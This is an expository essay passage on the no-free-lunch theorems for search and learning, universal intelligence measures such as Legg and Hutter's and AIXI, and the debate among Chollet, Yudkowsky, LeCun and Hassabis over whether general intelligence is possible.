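Both methods find a 1 in six of the eight functions, or three quarters, and so does every other method that looks up two different points. The first point has the value 1 in four functions. In two of the other four, the second point has the value 1, whichever point the method picks. The branching method uses the first value to choose its second point, but this doesn't raise its success rate, because the value at one point carries no information about the others when all eight functions count equally.

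### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the same result for search spaces of any finite size. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write it as

$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,a))\big) = \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

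- $f$ is a function that gives every point in a finite search space $\mathcal{X}$ a value from a finite set $\mathcal{Y}$. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all such functions, and it has $|\mathcal{Y}|^{|\mathcal{X}|}$ members.
- $a$ and $b$ are any two search algorithms. Each chooses its next point from the points and values it has seen so far, and never looks up the same point twice.
- $m$ is the number of points looked up, and $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that algorithm $a$ finds, in order.
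- $c$ is the performance measure, which can be any rule that turns such a list into a number, such as the highest value in it.
- $k$ is any score, and $\delta$ is 1 if the algorithm's score equals $k$ and 0 otherwise.

Each side of the equation counts the functions on which an algorithm gets the score $k$. The counts match for every $k$, so the two algorithms have the same average score and the same spread of scores. In the example, $c$ is the highest value found, $k$ is 1, and both sides equal 6.

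The proof shows that every possible list of $m$ values comes up in exactly $|\mathcal{Y}|^{|\mathcal{X}|-m}$ functions, whichever algorithm is searching. It proceeds by induction:

1. An algorithm chooses its first point before it has seen anything. If the value at that point is fixed, the other $|\mathcal{X}|-1$ points can still take any values, which leaves $|\mathcal{Y}|^{|\mathcal{X}|-1}$ functions.
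2. Suppose the claim is true for lists of $m$ values, and take all the functions that produce one particular list. The algorithm has seen the same points and values in all of them, so it now moves to the same new point. The functions divide equally among the possible values there, so each list of $m+1$ values comes up in $|\mathcal{Y}|^{|\mathcal{X}|-m-1}$ functions.

Scores depend only on the lists, so if two algorithms produce each list the same number of times as each other, they also produce each score the same number of times. In the table, each of the four possible lists appears twice in each column, which matches the formula $2^{3-2} = 2$.

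An algorithm that moves towards higher values is therefore no better on average at finding the maximum than one that moves towards lower values, and neither beats random search. If one algorithm outperforms another on some set of functions, it must do worse on average on the rest. Wolpert and Macready extended the result to algorithms that make random choices and, with some restrictions, to functions that change during the search.

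Two algorithms can have equal average performance even if one sometimes beats the other by a margin that the other never matches. Wolpert and Macready constructed a case with three points and three values in which one algorithm wins by 2 on a certain function, but the other never wins by that much. The second algorithm makes up for this with smaller wins.

The theorem also covers only *black-box* search, in which an algorithm learns about a function solely by looking up its values. This excludes, for example, branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of solutions by examining partial ones. Many practical algorithms also revisit points, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this breaks the conditions of the theorem. Wolpert and Macready avoid the problem by counting only distinct points.

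### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

If we keep only the four functions that have a 1 at the first point (100, 101, 110 and 111), a method that starts there succeeds on its first try in all four. A method that starts at the second or third point does so in only two.

The difference arises because the points are no longer interchangeable in the set. *Permuting* a function means rearranging its values over the points. Swapping the first two values of 100 gives 010, which is not among the four functions. A set is *closed under permutation* if it contains every rearrangement of every function in it. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally well over it if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

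The functions 100, 010 and 001 form a closed set. Any method finds the 1 on its first look-up in one case out of three, and needs two look-ups on average. For functions with $n$ equally good solutions among $|\mathcal{X}|$ points, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of look-ups needed to find one as

$$\frac{|\mathcal{X}|+1}{n+1}$$

If one point in a million is best and is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm needs about half a million look-ups on average to find it. Kearns and colleagues used a tree with a reward on one randomly chosen leaf. This is the same kind of problem, so a planner must try about half of the leaves on average.

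Partial knowledge may not help in such a set. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) points out that even an algorithm given the number of untested points with each value can't choose well among them, because every arrangement of those values over the points remains equally likely.

Closed sets are rare. With three points and two values, the functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set must include all of a group or none of it. That gives 15 non-empty closed sets out of 255, or about 6%. With four points, there are 31 out of 65,535, less than 0.05%. These percentages are a poor guide to the sets that engineers meet, because practical problems don't come from picking a set of functions at random.

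Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give a better reason to expect that practical sets are not closed. In most real search spaces, neighbouring points have related values. The temperature along a road, for example, might vary by ten degrees overall but never by more than one degree from one metre to the next. Shuffling the positions could put hot and cold points side by side, which would break the one-degree limit. The set of functions that satisfy the limit is therefore not closed. A limit on the number of local minima has the same effect if it excludes some arrangements of the same values.

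When a set of functions is not closed under permutation, some algorithms can do better than others on it, but the theorem doesn't identify them or show how large their advantage is. Igel and Toussaint call this possibility a "free appetizer". *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on small sets of binary functions. Such differences are expected under the 2001 theorem if those sets are not closed.

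### Unequal probabilities

Real problems are rarely equally likely. Igel and Toussaint prove that the equality still holds when probabilities are unequal if and only if rearrangements of the same values are equally likely. In the three-point example, 111 may be far more likely than 000, but 100, 010 and 001 must have the same probability. A distribution chosen at random meets this condition with probability zero.

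Even so, a regularity is useful only to someone who knows what it is. Suppose one of the three points is certain to have the value 1 and the other two have random values, but the searcher doesn't know which point is certain. A function's probability then depends only on how many 1s it contains. It is 1/12 for each function with one 1, 2/12 for each with two, and 3/12 for 111. The condition therefore holds, and no method beats any other. Each finds a 1 on its first look-up with probability 2/3. If the searcher learns that the first point is the certain one, it can start there and always find a 1 on its first look-up.

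Wolpert and Macready express this with a sum. If $P(f)$ is the probability of facing function $f$, an algorithm's expected performance is

$$\sum_f P(f) \times (\text{its performance on } f)$$

They describe the result as a measure of how well the algorithm is aligned with the distribution of problems. In their view, decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) have produced algorithms aligned with the cases that researchers care about. Training an amortised model on a distribution $p(x)$ is another way to achieve this alignment.

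The theorem for search assumes finite sets, and mathematicians disagree about whether it extends to continuous ones. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that there are no such theorems for functions of a real number, apart from a few extreme cases. In *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, Vose (2015) traces a similar claim to the requirement that functions be measurable, which excludes the most irregular ones. He maintains that the theorem holds for any search space without that requirement. The dispute has little practical effect because computers store numbers with limited precision, so every search space on a computer is finite.

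### Learning from examples

In *supervised learning*, a learner receives a training set of inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. Suppose a learner sees the values at the first two points in the example and has to predict the third. Whatever the two values are, exactly two of the eight functions match them, one with a 0 at the third point and one with a 1, so any prediction is wrong for one of the two functions.

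Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved general results of this kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state the main one for two labels as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim\mathcal{U},\; S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a learning situation, which specifies how often each input occurs and how likely each label is for that input. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over learning situations, and $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The algorithm $A$ turns $S$ into a classifier $A(S)$, a rule that gives every input a label. $L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}$ is the probability that $A(S)$ mislabels an input not in $S$. The result holds whenever $n$ is smaller than the number of possible inputs.

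Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the no-free-lunch result with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. After tasting six of them, a learner has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers, and any pair of predictions gets both bowls right in one of them, one bowl right in two, and neither right in the fourth.

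The theorem depends on which inputs are used to measure error and how errors are scored. Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training set, so a learner that remembers the labels it has seen can beat one that ignores them. Wolpert leaves out the training inputs to measure generalisation alone. In a 1995 working paper, he notes that his result holds for *zero-one loss*, where a prediction is either right or wrong, but not for squared error. If a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5.

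Wolpert applies the theorems to *cross-validation*, in which a developer holds back part of the data, trains several candidate algorithms on the rest, and chooses the one that best predicts the held-back part. He compares this with *anti-cross-validation*, which chooses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two procedures perform equally well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert admits that it is hard to find actual functions on which anti-cross-validation wins. He also observes that scientists compare theories in much the same way as cross-validation does, by testing them on new data, and that nobody questions this preference for theories that predict new data well, although nobody has expressed it as a precise assumption about the world.

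### A failure for every learner

Many textbooks give a weaker version that doesn't depend on how likely each problem is. In their 2014 textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every learner fails on some distribution on which another learner succeeds. Failure here means an expected error of at least 1/4, measured over all inputs, and the result holds when the training set contains at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs.

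To see where the 1/4 comes from, suppose there are 100 equally common inputs and the learner receives 50 examples. At least half of the inputs are then missing from the training set. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner mislabels half of the missing inputs, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the task on which the learner fails. The argument averages uniformly over labellings, but its conclusion doesn't assume anything about which labellings are likely.

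The other learner can be a program that ignores its data and always outputs this one labelling, which happens to be correct. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that succeeds on every task some other learner can handle. It doesn't show that a useful learner for a large class of tasks is impossible, or that a specialised learner would do better on the tasks people actually have.

### Predicting endless sequences

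Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that don't rely on an average. They concern a learner that sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predicts each digit before seeing it. The learner learns the sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is right.

Any method can learn only a *countable* set of sequences, meaning one whose members can be arranged in a numbered list. After any finite beginning, the method's own predictions determine a single continuation, and it can learn only the sequences produced this way. Finite beginnings can be listed with the shortest first, so the learnable sequences can be listed too. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, meaning that no such list could contain them all, so every method fails on uncountably many sequences, far more than it learns.

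Belot also considers a more lenient standard, which lets the learner keep making mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. A method that always predicts 1 meets this standard on any sequence that has arbitrary digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. There are uncountably many such sequences. Belot proves that the sequences on which the learner succeeds are still a negligible part of all sequences, according to a topological measure of size.

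Every method has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and learns none of the same sequences. Every method also has a superior, which learns everything it does and more, so some methods are strictly better than others but none is best. Combining the original method with a second one that learns some additional sequences produces a superior. The combined learner uses the original method when it has made an even number of mistakes and the second when it has made an odd number. If either method can learn the sequence, the combined learner eventually stops making mistakes.

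Most of these failures concern sequences that no computer program could generate, but there is no best method even for sequences that programs can generate. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that, for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. The program runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. Another program can predict this sequence perfectly by generating it in the same way.

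The theorems differ in how much they assume about the problems:

| Theorem | Assumption about the problems | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Search | All functions, or all rearrangements of the same values, are equally likely | Every non-repeating algorithm has the same average performance |
| Error outside the training set | All learning situations are equally likely | Every learner has the same average error |
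| Textbook version | None about how likely they are | Every learner fails on a task that another can handle |
| Infinite sequences | None about how likely they are | No method learns every sequence, and none is best |

### The dispute over the uniform average

The most common objection, which applies to the first two theorems, is that giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming a world without regularities. If a learner has seen a million inputs labelled 1, half of the functions that fit still label the next input 0, so all learners perform equally badly in such a world. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues made this point in 1995, when they described the uniform case as a random universe in which learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded.

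Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results and never meant it as a description of the world. He agrees that some algorithms perform better in practice because real problems are not uniformly distributed. But observing this doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The three-point example, in which one point is certain to be 1 but we don't know which, supports him because no method could use the regularity it contained.

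He also argues that the uniform case is typical, because every algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. This adds less than it seems to, because averaging all distributions with equal weight gives every function the same average probability, which is the uniform distribution again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a critic who doubts that all functions deserve equal weight can doubt the same about all distributions.

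Sterkenburg and Grünwald also disagree with Wolpert about the burden of proof. Wolpert asks anyone who prefers an algorithm to show that the real distribution favours it. But the claim that all algorithms are equivalent also depends on a distribution, and they see no reason to accept it without an argument. The logical possibility that the world has no regularities doesn't imply that the algorithms are equally good. They accept the weaker conclusion that no learner working from data alone can succeed in every situation, so every such learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the solutions that fit its data.

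### Simplicity and real problems

A natural candidate for that bias is *Occam's razor*, the preference for simple explanations. One way to measure simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all strings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones.

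*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a learner that prefers simple labellings has an advantage if simple labellings are more likely than complicated ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems "misguided" for real situations. It favours Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Such a learner assumes that there is some regularity but doesn't need to know in advance which kind.

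Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have chosen a particular distribution, one that favours short programs, and that this choice is consistent with his theorems. He is right about the logic. The remaining disagreement is over whether a preference for simplicity is a special assumption that needs its own defence or a minimal one that nearly everybody already makes.

A preference for simple functions seems to be less useful for search. Everitt and colleagues examine this case in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), and the advantage appears to be small, partly because a simple function can still be hard to search. "Zero everywhere except at point 48,201" is a short description, so a preference for simplicity gives such functions a fair amount of weight. But a searcher who doesn't know the number can do little better than try points one by one.

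Goldblum and colleagues argue empirically in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks fit it well. Highly complex data make up nearly all of the mathematical possibilities but are extremely rare in practice. One learner can therefore suit many real problems, even though it must fail on most imaginable ones. The theorems neither support nor refute this claim, because it concerns which problems occur. Evidence for it has to come from experiments, which can't guarantee that future problems will resemble past ones.

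### Justification relative to a model

The philosopher David Hume raised that last difficulty in the eighteenth century. He argued that logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, and that appealing to past experience to show this would be circular. Researchers who defend learning algorithms by claiming that the world is regular face the same problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald try to avoid it by changing what counts as a learning algorithm. The theorems treat an algorithm as a function of the data alone. But many standard methods take a second input, a *model*, which is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. The user supplies the assumptions separately for each application, so the method doesn't have to rely on a general claim about the world. One such method, *empirical risk minimisation*, selects the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors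 on the training set.

Suppose the user's model for the three points contains only the constant functions, 000 and 111. If the true function is constant, then after seeing one label, a learner that picks the better-fitting hypothesis predicts the other two points correctly, and a learner that picks the worse-fitting one gets both wrong. Averaged over all eight functions, the two learners have the same error outside the training set. Relative to the model, however, the first is better, and one can prove this without claiming that the world contains only constant functions.

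Learning theory provides similar guarantees for larger models. For Bayesian methods, the second input is a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive. If the prior expresses the user's actual beliefs, no other method has a lower expected error according to those beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald justify cross-validation over anti-cross-validation in the same relative way.

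This explains why some methods are sensible and others perverse, but it leaves open whether the user has chosen a good model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that each assumption needs evidence, which rests on further assumptions, and so on without end. They think this is closer to how enquiry works, since a chemist who defends a result argues about contaminated samples and faulty instruments, not about whether nature is regular. Critics of Hume's argument have disagreed for decades about whether this answers the sceptic. A justification relative to a stated model may be enough for choosing between algorithms.

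### Counting evaluations and counting time

The theorem for search measures effort by the number of distinct points an algorithm looks up. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude running time. Two programs that visit the same points in the same order get the same score, even if one takes a microsecond to choose each point and the other takes a year.

The theorem therefore can't explain why amortisation saves computation. In the corridor, the planner and the robot with the table walk through the same cells and earn the same reward, and the theorem doesn't count how much each calculates along the way. A planner also isn't a black-box searcher, because its world model and reward function give it more information than a list of values would.

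The theorem does help determine whether amortisation can save any computation. If every function were equally likely and each new problem were drawn independently, a network could learn nothing from solved problems that would help with the next one, just as knowing some randomly generated encryption keys doesn't help anyone guess another. When problems do share structure, the saving depends on the amounts of computation in the break-even formula, none of which appear in the theorem.

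## Do the theorems rule out general agents?

Some prominent researchers say that general intelligence can't exist, and several of them cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof. But people use the word "general" in at least three ways, and the theorems affect each of them differently:

- An agent can be *good at every computable task*, meaning any task that a computer program could set and score.
- It can be *good at human tasks*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way. As Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, he means every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists.
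- It can be *able to learn many tasks*, even if it does badly at most of them before it has practised.

A collection of 10,000 separate programs, one for each human occupation, might be good at human tasks but unable to learn a new task. A newborn child can do almost none of these tasks but can learn them, so it is general only in the third sense.

No computer program can be good at every computable task. Putnam's argument shows this for prediction, since for any computable predictor another program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. But the no-free-lunch theorems don't show that all methods are equally good at the tasks people care about. They give a task such as recognising friends' faces the same weight as every version of it in which somebody has shuffled the names among the photographs, and nobody needs the shuffled versions. Whether an agent can learn "many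 tasks" depends on which tasks are counted and how much weight each one gets.

### An average over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed counting all computable environments but giving simple ones more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which can use its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.
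- $\mu$ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

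Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Equal weights are impossible here because there are infinitely many environments.

A specialist gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, an IBM computer that played chess extremely well and could do nothing else. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), perfect play would add less than $10^{-300}$ to the score. A 1% improvement in a single environment that took 20 bits to describe would add about $10^{-8}$. By this measure, a simple program that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats them is more intelligent than Deep Blue. This ranking makes sense for a measure of breadth, but the score depends mostly on very simple environments and is a poor guide to how well an agent would do any particular job.

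AIXI, an idealised agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment compatible with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute $K$ exactly. For the same reason, Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula isn't straightforward.

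The formula also leaves out how an agent reaches its decisions. Legg and Hutter say they don't mind whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table. A planner and a table with the same policy therefore get the same score, however much computation or storage each one needs.

Critics told Legg and Hutter that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments uniformly. This is correct, but their argument then depends on the weights they chose. They justify these by Occam's razor, which they say is generally considered the rational choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

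### How the score depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, the language is a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. The choice of language matters fairly little for measuring the complexity of data. A translator program of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so the complexities measured in the two languages differ by at most a constant. A poor choice also adds only a limited number of errors in sequence prediction.

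Agents have no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose an environment has two doors, one leading to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward forever. A designer can construct a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it chooses the good door and below 0.001 if it chooses the bad one.

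The designer can work out which door AIXI would choose under an ordinary language and put the zero reward behind that door. The most intelligent agent under one language is then close to the bottom of the scale under another. Conversely, any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some language.

AIXI's beliefs also depend on a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can make it perform badly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is almost certain that any departure from a chosen policy will end all reward. While AIXI follows the policy, it never gets evidence against this belief, because it would observe the same things if the belief were false. It departs only when the policy's expected reward is close to zero. AIXI may therefore keep to a policy that predicts only a third of binary digits correctly, even though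 random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes its rival. Belot's result that every predictor has a superior doesn't contradict this, because he counts only whether a learner eventually stops making mistakes, whereas Leike and Hutter count the reward lost along the way.

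Nobody would design a practical programming language like this, but researchers haven't found a principle that excludes such languages. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other using short programs. For a dogmatic prior that keeps the agent on a chosen policy until expected reward falls below 0.001, 10 bits are enough in one direction. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on how complicated the policy is. The requirement might therefore exclude priors that favour complicated policies, but not one that favours "always go left". It also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

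Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorem through its choice of weights for environments, and an agent's score is meaningful only relative to that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reached the same position on learning algorithms, which they justify relative to a model.

### Coins and octopuses

One can also compare how general two agents are without choosing weights for every environment, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He was responding to an essay by François Chollet, creator of the machine learning library Keras, against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet says that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this "for a fact". He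 adds that every known intelligent system is highly specialised, as an octopus is in being an octopus and a human in being human.

Yudkowsky answered with predictors of coin flips. The first always gives heads a probability of 73%. The second uses *Laplace's rule of succession*, which gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. It starts at 50% and learns the coin's bias from experience. A person is more general still, because a person shown HTTHTTHTT will notice the repeating pattern, while Laplace's rule only learns that about a third of the flips are heads. At the far end is Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a short program generates.

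The cost of this extra generality is easy to calculate for the first two. A standard penalty for a prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over 1,000 flips, the average total penalties are:

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Fair coin | Coin with 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 73% | 841 | 1,172 | 1,789 |
| Always says 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
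| Laplace's rule | 846 | 1,004 | 371 |

Laplace's rule loses to each specialist by only about four or five bits on that specialist's own coin, and usually wins by hundreds of bits on the other coins. Yudkowsky concludes that generality may sacrifice some performance, but only a fairly small amount.

Chollet also asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, given that the brain has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. Yudkowsky separates two possibilities. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the rule that always predicts 73% and can't learn anything else, in which case it would stay specialised. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule also starts at 73%, but after 1,000 flips of the 7% coin its prediction would fall to about 13%, and it would keep improving. Human learning as a whole seems closer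 to the second, since people learn to fly aeroplanes and have walked on the Moon.

This answers Chollet's argument from the theorem, but the coin example leaves out computation. A method that loses little accuracy can still need a lot of computation. Laplace's rule needs almost none, whereas Solomonoff induction needs more than any computer could supply.

### How efficiently an agent learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a definition of intelligence that allows for degrees of generality. It argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer an ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't make the same inference about a machine built or trained for chess.

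François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. Roughly, his measure combines the skill a system reaches with how far it had to generalise, then divides by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it used. The ChessBench networks learned from billions of evaluated moves. A person can become a decent player after perhaps a few thousand games, so the person would score much higher on this measure despite losing to the largest network.

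The measure doesn't conflict with the theorems because its definition includes the scope of tasks. One agent can learn more efficiently than another on human-like tasks and less efficiently on random ones.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, build on Chollet's definition and describe the remaining trade-off: the more an algorithm assumes about the regularities in its world, the more efficient it can be, but the fewer problems it covers and the greater the risk that its assumptions are wrong. They don't quantify the trade-off, and the coin example suggests it can be very mild or very steep. Replacing a fixed 73% with Laplace's rule removes a strong assumption and adds about five bits.

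### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute returned in late 2025, when Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are under an illusion when they see themselves as general. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't keep a large search tree in memory.

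Hassabis replied on X that December, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent around the distribution it learns. But he said that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. In response to the chess example, he said it was remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

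In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

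Both arguments prove less than they seem to. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a learning program. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. Hassabis's strongest evidence is therefore what people have learned to do, not the comparison with Turing machines.

The argument that a system can master only a sliver of all possible tasks applies to every finite system. An input made up of 100 yes-or-no values can take about $10^{30}$ forms, and there are $2^{10^{30}}$ ways to label those forms yes or no. A system with $10^{15}$ bits of memory can represent at most $2^{10^{15}}$ of these labellings, a vanishing fraction. But almost all the others are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so the fraction doesn't measure how many useful tasks a system can master.

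Hassabis and LeCun can both be right about Magnus Carlsen, the leading human chess player, because they set different standards. LeCun and his co-authors compare Carlsen with the best computers and conclude that he isn't objectively good at chess. Hassabis asks whether people can take up an activity that evolution never prepared them for.

### The case for specialisation, premise by premise

The argument in Goldfeder and colleagues goes further than the reply to Hassabis. It runs roughly as follows:

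1. Human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and they remain poor at much else.
2. A useful definition of AGI must describe something feasible, deserve the word "general", and allow researchers to measure progress.
3. Definitions that require ability at every computable task describe something infeasible.
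4. Definitions limited to human abilities, or to economically valuable work, cover only some tasks and so don't deserve the word "general".
5. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task will do better at it than a system that covers many.
6. Researchers should therefore give up AGI as a goal and pursue *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. This means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

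The first and fourth premises depend largely on the meaning of "general". The paper anticipates this objection and replies that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. It warns that developers who treat human ability as the standard may neglect valuable tasks that people are very bad at. That warning is sensible, but it doesn't bear on whether a system with all human abilities can exist.

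The conclusion is close to the view it opposes. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any human task would be general in the third sense, and more capable than many definitions of AGI require. If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out AGI, it would rule out this system too. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by including only tasks with some utility, a term they don't define precisely. Supporters of AGI can restrict the tasks in the same way.

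To support its third premise, the paper cites the theorem as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. But an agent can be good at many tasks without being the best at any of them. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a program that only folds proteins does no better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

The paper also points out that planning is intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect that planning well in arbitrary environments would take little computation. A specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting its environments and goals and using their structure. This argument is better than the one from the theorem because it concerns computation directly. Still, a general agent could use the same structure if it recognised which kind of problem it was facing.

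### Finite resources and shared structure

The fifth premise rests on an argument about resources. If an agent divides a fixed amount of energy equally among $n$ tasks, each task gets $1/n$ of it, and this share approaches zero as $n$ grows. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues introduce it as another way of framing the theorem. The theorem doesn't involve energy and would still hold for an algorithm with an unlimited supply.

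The resource argument needs a premise of its own, which is that work on one task does little for the others. Suppose it costs $c$ to learn a task to some required standard, and a share $s$ of that work is the same for every task. A single system that learns $n$ tasks then costs

$$C(n) = sc + n(1-s)c$$

because its developers pay for the common part only once. For 100 tasks, the costs compare like this:

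| Share of common work | 100 specialists, trained separately | One system for all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100c$ | $100c$ |
| 50% | $100c$ | $50.5c$ |
| 90% | $100c$ | $10.9c$ |
| 100% | $100c$ | $c$ |

In the row with 90% common work, if every system gets the same budget $c$, a specialist reaches the required standard at its task. The general system falls well short, because after the common part it has only $0.1c$ left for the specific parts of 100 tasks, which need $10c$. But to cover all 100 tasks, the general system needs only about a ninth of the total budget that 100 specialists would need. Anyone claiming that specialists do better therefore has to specify whether the budget is per system or for the whole set of tasks.

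Whether a finite budget can cover infinitely many tasks also depends on $s$. If each task needs even a little work of its own, the budget eventually runs out. But if one rule covers all the tasks, further tasks may require nothing extra. Learning the procedure for long multiplication takes a fixed effort, and the procedure works for infinitely many problems. The short formula for the corridor's optimal values likewise covers every goal, however long the corridor is.

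Learning several tasks together can also make a system worse. This is called *negative transfer*, and it happens when tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, or when training for one task changes the parameters in a way that harms another. The formula above leaves this out, so it overstates the case for the general system when tasks conflict. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can help when tasks share structure and do harm when they compete.

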